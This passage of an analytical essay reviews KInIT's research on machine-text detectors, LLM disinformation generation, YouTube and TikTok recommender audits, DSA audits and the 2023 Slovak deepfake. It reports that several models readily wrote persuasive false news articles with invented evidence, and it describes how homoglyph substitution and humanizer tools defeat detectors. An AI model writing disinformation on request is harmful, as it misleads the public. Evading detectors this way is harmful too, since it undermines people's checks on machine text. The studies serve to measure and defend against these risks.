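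The results for Central Europe look better. *CEAID* (Macko and Kopal, 2025) compared detectors in Croatian, Czech, German, Hungarian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian. The best detector, trained on German, Polish and Hungarian, scored 0.98 in Slovak. The best statistical method scored 0.79 overall. A detector for the region therefore doesn't need training texts in every language spoken there, which helps small countries. But the test texts came from the two earlier benchmarks and from models such as GPT-3.5, so the 0.98 score is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on Slovak text from a model released in 2026.

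Macko and Kopal also disguised some texts by replacing letters with look-alike characters. The best detector's score fell only from 0.97 to 0.94, but a smaller trained detector's fell from 0.95 to 0.52. The score of the statistical method Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.80 to 0.08, so it nearly always rated the disguised machine text as more human than real human text. When a newer model paraphrased the texts, the trained detectors' scores rose slightly.

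Unfamiliar texts remain the central problem for detectors. KInIT's competition entry, *mdok of KInIT* (2025), calls robustness to them "still challenging". *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) examines the drawbacks of making detectors generalise to them, and *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) examines how to adapt detectors as texts change. The latter also cites free "humanizer" tools, including one from Grammarly, so evading a detector no longer requires specialist skills.

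### Whether models will write disinformation

KInIT has also studied how readily language models produce disinformation. Bieliková told WeLiveSecurity, ESET's news site, that researchers should study models themselves and not just run the standardised tests that the models' creators use, and she gave KInIT's experiments as an example.

*Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2023), which Bieliková co-wrote, tested ten models by asking them for English news articles supporting 20 false narratives that fact-checkers had documented, on subjects including COVID-19, the war in Ukraine and American elections. Two people rated each of the 840 articles from seven of the models, and GPT-4 rated all 1,200 articles.

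Falcon refused 35 of its 120 requests and added a disclaimer to 11 more articles. ChatGPT refused three and added 12 disclaimers. The other five models that people rated never refused or added a disclaimer. Some of these were too weak to write a convincing article, but Vicuna and the largest GPT-3 model produced plausible ones with new arguments and invented evidence. The models' articles also tended to support regional narratives more, perhaps because the models lacked the information to contradict them. This is worrying for a country like Slovakia, though the study tested only English.

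GPT-4 counted 42 refusals and 24 disclaimers from Llama-2, which suggests that a safer model was possible even in 2023. But GPT-4's counts are rough. In Falcon's articles, it found 52 disclaimers where the human raters found 11, and it found only about half of the refusals.

A KInIT team without Bieliková then tested articles aimed at particular audiences. *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (Zugecova, Macko and colleagues, 2024) covered six models, six narratives and seven broad groups, such as parents, students and European conservatives. About two-thirds of the 378 texts from Google's Gemma 2 contained a refusal, compared with at most 1% for GPT-4o, Mistral Nemo and Vicuna. Across all six models, refusals fell by about a third when the request described the audience in detail, compared with requests that mentioned no audience.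 The researchers warn that something else, such as the length of the request, may explain the drop.

Personalisation made the articles only slightly harder to detect. Three detectors caught an average of 91% of the ordinary articles and 88% of the most personalised ones, and the best detector caught over 99% of both. The collection contained no human-written articles, so these figures don't measure how often the detectors would mistake human writing for machine-written text.

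The two studies show that builders could make a model refuse more often and that many hadn't, but the refusal rates don't carry over to the models of 2026. Neither study measured whether anyone believed the articles. Zugecova and colleagues acknowledge the counterargument that the hard part of a campaign is reaching people, which easily generated text does little to solve, and that targeted messages have only limited persuasive effects. I think this is a good reason not to equate more text with more influence. It is a weaker reason for builders to leave out safeguards, since refusals here barely inconvenience honest users.

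### What a flag is worth

Suppose that a machine wrote 2,000 of 100,000 posts. A detector that catches half of them and wrongly flags 1% of human posts will flag 1,000 machine-written posts and 980 human ones, so people wrote nearly half of the posts it flags.

These rates are close to those in *Beyond Speculation* (Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), whose combined detector caught 50% of machine-written texts on MultiSocial and wrongly flagged 1.1% of human ones. The table compares them, rounded, with the RobIndAI detector's results on the mixed collection.

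| Share of posts written by a machine | Correct flags if the detector catches 50% and wrongly flags 1% | Correct flags if it catches 52% and wrongly flags 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% | 54% |
| 50% | 98% | 91% |

In its main finding, *Beyond Speculation* reports that a detector flagged 0.93% of MultiClaim's social media posts from 2021 as machine-written, 1.85% of those from 2023 and 2.15% of those from early 2024. The researchers argue that at least 93% of the flags are correct, but that figure comes from test sets in which machines wrote about half the texts or more. ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021. If all the flags from that year were mistakes, and the detector wrongly flagged the same share of posts in 2023, about half the flags from 2023 were mistakes too.

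The rise is probably real, since a constant error rate wouldn't produce it. The true share in 2023 could be close to 2%, because the detector misses so many machine-written texts. Detectors can therefore be useful for following a trend even when they are too unreliable to judge a single post.

Even when a detector correctly flags a text as machine-written, the flag is weak evidence that the text is false. In a set of English articles about American elections, Macko and colleagues flagged 3.27% of the fake ones and 2.61% of the real ones. With equal numbers of each, a flag would raise the probability that an article is fake from 50% to only 56%. Among MultiClaim posts, the detector flagged 1.36% of those rated false and 0.76% of those rated true, but the second figure represents only about six posts. The researchers say their results don't show significantly more use of language models for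 disinformation than for legitimate purposes.

The RobIndAI project counts machine-generated text as a positive indicator of mass-spread disinformation, according to KInIT's *RobIndAI*. Macko and colleagues argue in their robustness paper that such text deserves less trust because it is quick to produce and may contain invented facts. This argument was more persuasive when few people wrote with AI. A doctor who uses a language model to polish a correct warning in a second language can now get the same flag as a propagandist. Newspapers' attitudes to AI writing are changing too. *The Wall Street Journal* defended a billionaire's use of AI to write an opinion piece, according to an August 2026 *Washington Post* report cited in *IdeaLens* (2026).

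The table implies that as more people write with AI, a flagged text will be more likely to be machine-written. The flag will also be weaker evidence that the text is false, because so many honest texts will be flagged. Machine authorship may still be informative when hundreds of new accounts post reworded versions of one story, since it helps explain how a small group could produce them. For the police forces that VIGILANT was meant to help, a flag on a single post is a poor reason to investigate its author.

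## Recommendation algorithms, platforms and Bieliková's views on the risks to society

### The optimisation argument

Checking texts one at a time doesn't change which texts people see. On most platforms a recommender system decides that, and Bieliková's main public argument about social media concerns what these systems aim for. She set it out for Haraj in 2024, when he asked about developers with bad intentions. It has four premises:

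1. An algorithm optimises a function, and people choose the function.
2. Social networks chose to keep users on the platform.
3. Users react more to vulgar and emotional content.
4. The algorithm picks up these reactions without understanding them or knowing that anything is wrong.

A feed can therefore manipulate people even if none of its developers meant any harm. Bad intentions usually come later, she said, when someone sees what is happening and leaves it alone because it makes a lot of money.

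Suppose a recommender expects a reader to spend 20 seconds on a calm report about a hospital and 45 seconds on an angry, false one. If it ranks stories by expected time, the false one comes first. If the company subtracts 30 seconds from the expected time of any story that fact-checkers have refuted, the false one drops to 15 and the calm one comes first. The predictions are the same in both cases, but the company has changed how it uses them to rank stories.

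The first premise is hard to dispute. The second simplifies, since a platform can have several goals at once, but the motive is clear because engagement brings in advertising revenue, as McCormick points out when introducing an interview with Bieliková in *The 'information bubble'*. Some evidence also supports the third. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), internal documents released by the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen in 2021 showed that inflammatory posts got more promotion.

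The conclusion is less certain, because content that doesn't make people angry can also hold their attention. A recommender built to hold attention can show recipes to people who will watch them for an hour. Finding out what platforms recommend requires experiments.

### What YouTube recommended in 2021

An algorithmic audit tests a platform from outside with controlled accounts. Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, which Bieliková co-wrote, ran one in March 2021. It worked like this:

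1. The researchers chose five topics with well-known false stories: the 9/11 attacks, the moon landing, "chemtrails" behind aircraft, the flat earth and vaccines. For each, they collected 40 popular videos promoting the false story and 40 debunking it.
2. A program, or bot, logged in to YouTube as a 30-year-old in Virginia. It recorded the home page and the results of five searches before it had watched anything.
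3. The bot watched the 40 promoting videos for up to 30 minutes each. It recorded the recommendations after every video and repeated the searches after every second one.
4. It then did the same with the 40 debunking videos.
5. The researchers labelled what YouTube had offered as promoting (1), neutral (0) or debunking (−1), and averaged the labels. A list of ten recommendations with four promoting videos, one debunking video and five neutral ones would score 0.3.

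The team ran ten bots per topic because the recommendations given to bots with identical settings overlapped by only about 70%. Of the 17,405 different videos the bots came across, they labelled 2,914 by hand. These covered all the search results but only the recommendations at the start and end of each watching phase.

Watching videos that promoted misinformation made recommendations significantly worse for two of the five topics. The share of such videos rose from 14% to 43% for 9/11 and from 2% to 13% for vaccines. Recommendations for the other three topics didn't change significantly, and search results didn't get significantly worse for any topic.

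Watching debunking videos then improved the recommendations for every topic except the moon landing. For 9/11, the share of promoting videos fell back to 13%. For the flat earth, the share of debunking videos rose from 16% to 48%. These results are encouraging for users who want to leave a "filter bubble", a feed that mostly confirms what they already believe. But the researchers programmed the bots to watch the debunking videos, and someone who believes that the US government blew up the twin towers is unlikely to watch 40 videos disputing it.

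The team had expected less misinformation than a similar study found in 2019, because YouTube had promised changes, but they found no significant difference overall. Recommendations about vaccines had become worse, with debunking videos down from 29% to 9%. The algorithm may not be the only cause, because the pandemic had also brought many new videos on the subject. In a 2023 extension, which Bieliková also co-wrote, the team trained a classifier on the hand-labelled videos to label the rest and reached the same main conclusion.

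The audit supports a weaker claim than Bieliková's argument might suggest. YouTube's recommender could lead a user deeper into a false story, but it didn't for most of the topics. The findings describe YouTube in 2021, and both the platform and its content have changed since.

### What TikTok recommended in 2025 and 2026

The newer audits come from the AI-Auditology project, and Bieliková is not among their authors. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used 68 accounts that posed as Americans aged 18 to 24. Most ran in September 2025 and four in January 2026. Each account first searched for its topic and watched 25 videos that matched its views. It then scrolled through TikTok's main feed for about an hour a day, for up to 15 days.

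In one group of 32 accounts, each began with both cooking and a divisive topic. Cooking took over almost completely. A second group of 32 began with only the divisive topic but watched, liked and saved any cooking video that turned up later. There were eight accounts per topic, half on each side of the issue, and the amount of content they saw on their topic varied enormously:

| Topic | Videos on the topic, all eight accounts together |
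|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

All the accounts liked every cooking video they saw, but that alone doesn't explain why cooking spread, because it stayed at about a quarter of the feeds of accounts interested in politics. Popularity doesn't explain the gap either, because hashtags on vaccines and US politics have similar numbers of uses. TikTok may be holding back topics that attract misinformation. If so, it is holding back more than misinformation, since half of the climate accounts were looking for videos in favour of climate action and they also saw almost none.

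These results fit Bieliková's first premise, that companies can choose what a recommender does. They count against the idea that a feed built to hold attention must be full of provocative content.

Political accounts with a single viewpoint mostly got videos that matched it, with no drift to either side over time. The four accounts that followed both sides got far more left-leaning videos than right-leaning ones. Earlier studies had found that TikTok favoured the right. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the US that January may explain their result. Four accounts are too few to settle the matter.

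### Advertising to children

Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, studied commercial influence on TikTok. They ran three pairs of accounts for ten days. The accounts in each pair had the same gender, location and interest, but one user was 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. Software sorted the 7,095 videos the accounts received and found 1,346 with a commercial purpose.

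The DSA bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, which here means using personal data to predict their interests. It counts a video as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it. If a cosmetics company pays an influencer to praise a face cream and pays TikTok nothing, the ban doesn't apply.

TikTok seemed to respect the ban. In the fitness pair, the adult's account received 301 paid advertisements and the minor's received none. But KInIT's *What do children see on TikTok?* (2026) reports that 84% of the commercial videos minors saw were unlabelled promotion, compared with about 51% for adults. For the girl interested in beauty, 92% of commercial videos were about beauty. By the researchers' measure, commercial content outside the ban matched minors' interests five to eight times more strongly than paid advertisements matched adults' interests.

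Some of these figures sound worse than they are. Minors saw less commercial content overall, and without paid advertisements, unlabelled promotion makes up a larger share of the remainder. An account that watches beauty videos will also get more beauty videos, and many of those sell something. KInIT writes that the algorithm targeted the girl with commercial content, but an ordinary recommender could produce the same feed without distinguishing advertising from anything else. The exact numbers are also uncertain, because there were only three pairs and the software identified the type of advertising correctly in about 90% of 113 hand-checked videos.

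Whichever explanation is right, a 16-year-old still sees advertising matched to her interests, so the gap in the law is real. Other EU rules prohibit hidden marketing, but they don't require platforms to stop recommending it to children who are likely to want the product. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues propose defining advertising by its commercial purpose and extending the ban on profiling to everything that definition covers. That seems sensible, though platforms would then have to recognise unlabelled promotion reliably.

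### What artificial accounts leave out

An audit shows how a platform responds to a certain behaviour, but not how many people behave that way, what they would have looked for anyway or whether they believe what they see. Tomlein and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think people's own biases matter more than algorithms.

The TikTok accounts also behaved unusually, since few people like and save every video on a topic they follow. All the accounts were new, and TikTok may treat new accounts differently. Such accounts also can't test whether emotional content holds attention, the third premise of Bieliková's argument, because the researchers decide in advance what the accounts react to. Studies with volunteers can get closer to real behaviour, but they raise privacy problems and make it harder to isolate the algorithm's effect.

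### Official audits and closed data

The DSA requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues read the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which came out in late 2024. The accounting firm EY audited the first three and KPMG audited TikTok.

The auditors tested the same duties in different ways. The ban on profiled advertising applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. For Facebook, EY took this to refer to the age the user had given. For YouTube, EY said it had validated how the platform separates minors from adults, but it published no accuracy figures.

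Platforms must also let users change how recommendations work. EY confirmed that Facebook offered such settings. KPMG asked whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the period and wrote that it couldn't get enough evidence. TikTok then received a negative conclusion where the others received positive ones. That creates a bad incentive, especially as platforms choose and pay their auditors, because an auditor that checks less thoroughly has fewer problems to report.

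KInIT's team saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential parts may describe better tests. The team also has an interest in its recommendation to make more use of the kind of audit that KInIT builds. But it acknowledges that simulated users are artificial, results are hard to replicate, and bots can't inspect a company's security or internal procedures. The two kinds of audit work best together.

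Researchers could learn more if platforms gave them data. Under the DSA, approved researchers can request non-public data through a national regulator, according to detailed rules that the European Commission adopted in July 2025. Researchers studying systemic risks can also ask platforms for access to public data.

KInIT's *When Research APIs Close the Door* (2025) describes the institute's attempts to get research access to TikTok. The first application, in December 2023, failed because KInIT was not a university, although TikTok's published criteria asked for a non-profit academic institution. The second, in January 2025, failed after five months because KInIT lacked formal tax-exempt status, which the criteria did not mention either. The limited access that TikTok eventually granted was of little use.

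Because of refusals like these, researchers turn to audits with artificial accounts, which don't need the platform's cooperation but break its terms of service. Pecher and colleagues argue that the DSA permits such audits for research on systemic risks. The paragraph they cite concerns access to public data, and it is unclear whether it covers fake accounts that like and save videos.

### The 2023 election deepfake

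Bieliková thinks falsehoods in people's feeds are a serious danger. In early 2025 she described propaganda to WeLiveSecurity as "a direct manipulation of human thinking" on a scale that nobody had imagined a few decades ago. However, even a feed full of falsehoods does limited political harm if it changes few minds.

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023, a fake audio recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leading pro-European candidate, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. It spread widely during the period before the vote when the media may not discuss the campaign. Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, and some foreign newspapers asked whether this was the first election swung by a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI.

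De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argue in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that this explanation is far too simple. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, pro-Russian sites had been active for more than a decade, and many voters already agreed with Fico. Part of the case for the deepfake's influence was Šimečka's lead in the exit polls, but this could be explained by Fico's supporters being less willing to talk to pollsters. Exit polls also question people after they have voted, so any votes changed by the recording should have shown up in the results.

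None of this proves the recording had no effect. De Nadal and Jančárik also criticise researchers who play down misinformation, because much of it spreads through private messaging apps, where it is hard to measure. Prominent Slovak politicians also shared the recording, and a better recommender would do little to stop politicians from passing a fake to people who already follow them.

They also warn that alarm about misinformation can threaten free expression by leading to laws that governments then use against critics. They cite findings that such laws have weakened protections for independent journalism, including in Germany and Hungary. This is a strong objection to letting the state decide what is true, but a weaker one to most of what Bieliková and KInIT propose. Showing readers credibility signals does not remove any content, and outside audits put pressure on platforms without telling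 anyone what to say. The risk would grow if regulators began to treat a low credibility score as grounds for hiding a post.

### Pace, children and company money

Bieliková told Haraj in 2024 that AI both produces confusion and helps to remove it. KInIT's work supports this, since the same kind of model can write a false article and find the fact-check that refutes it. She was happy with the direction of AI, but said that it was perhaps moving "a little too fast" and that people were not prepared. Slovak policymakers take notice of her. *Vízia AI pre Slovensko* (2025), the AI vision published by MIRRI, the ministry responsible for digitalisation, cites a text she contributed to a book that year.

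In early 2025 Bieliková told WeLiveSecurity that slowing down was impossible without a "paradigm shift", given global competition and the concentration of wealth in private companies. Later events partly support her. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which shows that a company can slow down by choice. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Slowing the whole field would take an agreement among competitors or governments, which may be the kind of shift she meant.

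Bieliková didn't expect a slowdown, so she called for investing at least as much in research on how technology affects people as in the technology itself. Matching what companies spend on models and data centres is unrealistic and unnecessary, because useful studies can be cheap. One study exposed a gap in the law on advertising to children using only six accounts.

Bieliková also worries that children chat with AI systems, liken them to humans and trust them without understanding the content. She contrasted this with alcohol, which the law keeps from minors. The comparison suggests an age limit, though she spoke only of setting boundaries. KInIT's article on TikTok argues firmly against banning children from social media, because it says a ban would drive them to less regulated places and relieve platforms of the need to make their services safer. Chatbots are a different product, but an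 age limit for them would face the same objections.

Bieliková said that research on AI's effects has no direct commercial value, so companies are unlikely to fund much of it voluntarily. But she also feared that the public sector has no chance of dealing with these problems without large companies' help. Both may be true, but KInIT's researchers criticise the DSA audits partly because platforms pay for them, and the same concern applies to an AI company that funds research on its own models. Such companies could instead pay into a common fund and let others choose the research questions and decide what to publish.

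Of Bieliková's early-2025 remarks, those about what AI can do have aged least well. She granted that AI had a certain level of intelligence, but said it did not truly understand what it was doing and lacked consciousness. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem open since 1991. If understanding means being able to work out something new and difficult, it is hard to deny that these models have it, at least in mathematics. The proof is no evidence either way about understanding in the sense of being aware of the ideas, or about her claim that AI lacks consciousness.

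Her argument about platforms doesn't depend on the answer, because a recommender that understood exactly why a post makes people angry would still rank that post first if the company trained it only to hold their attention.
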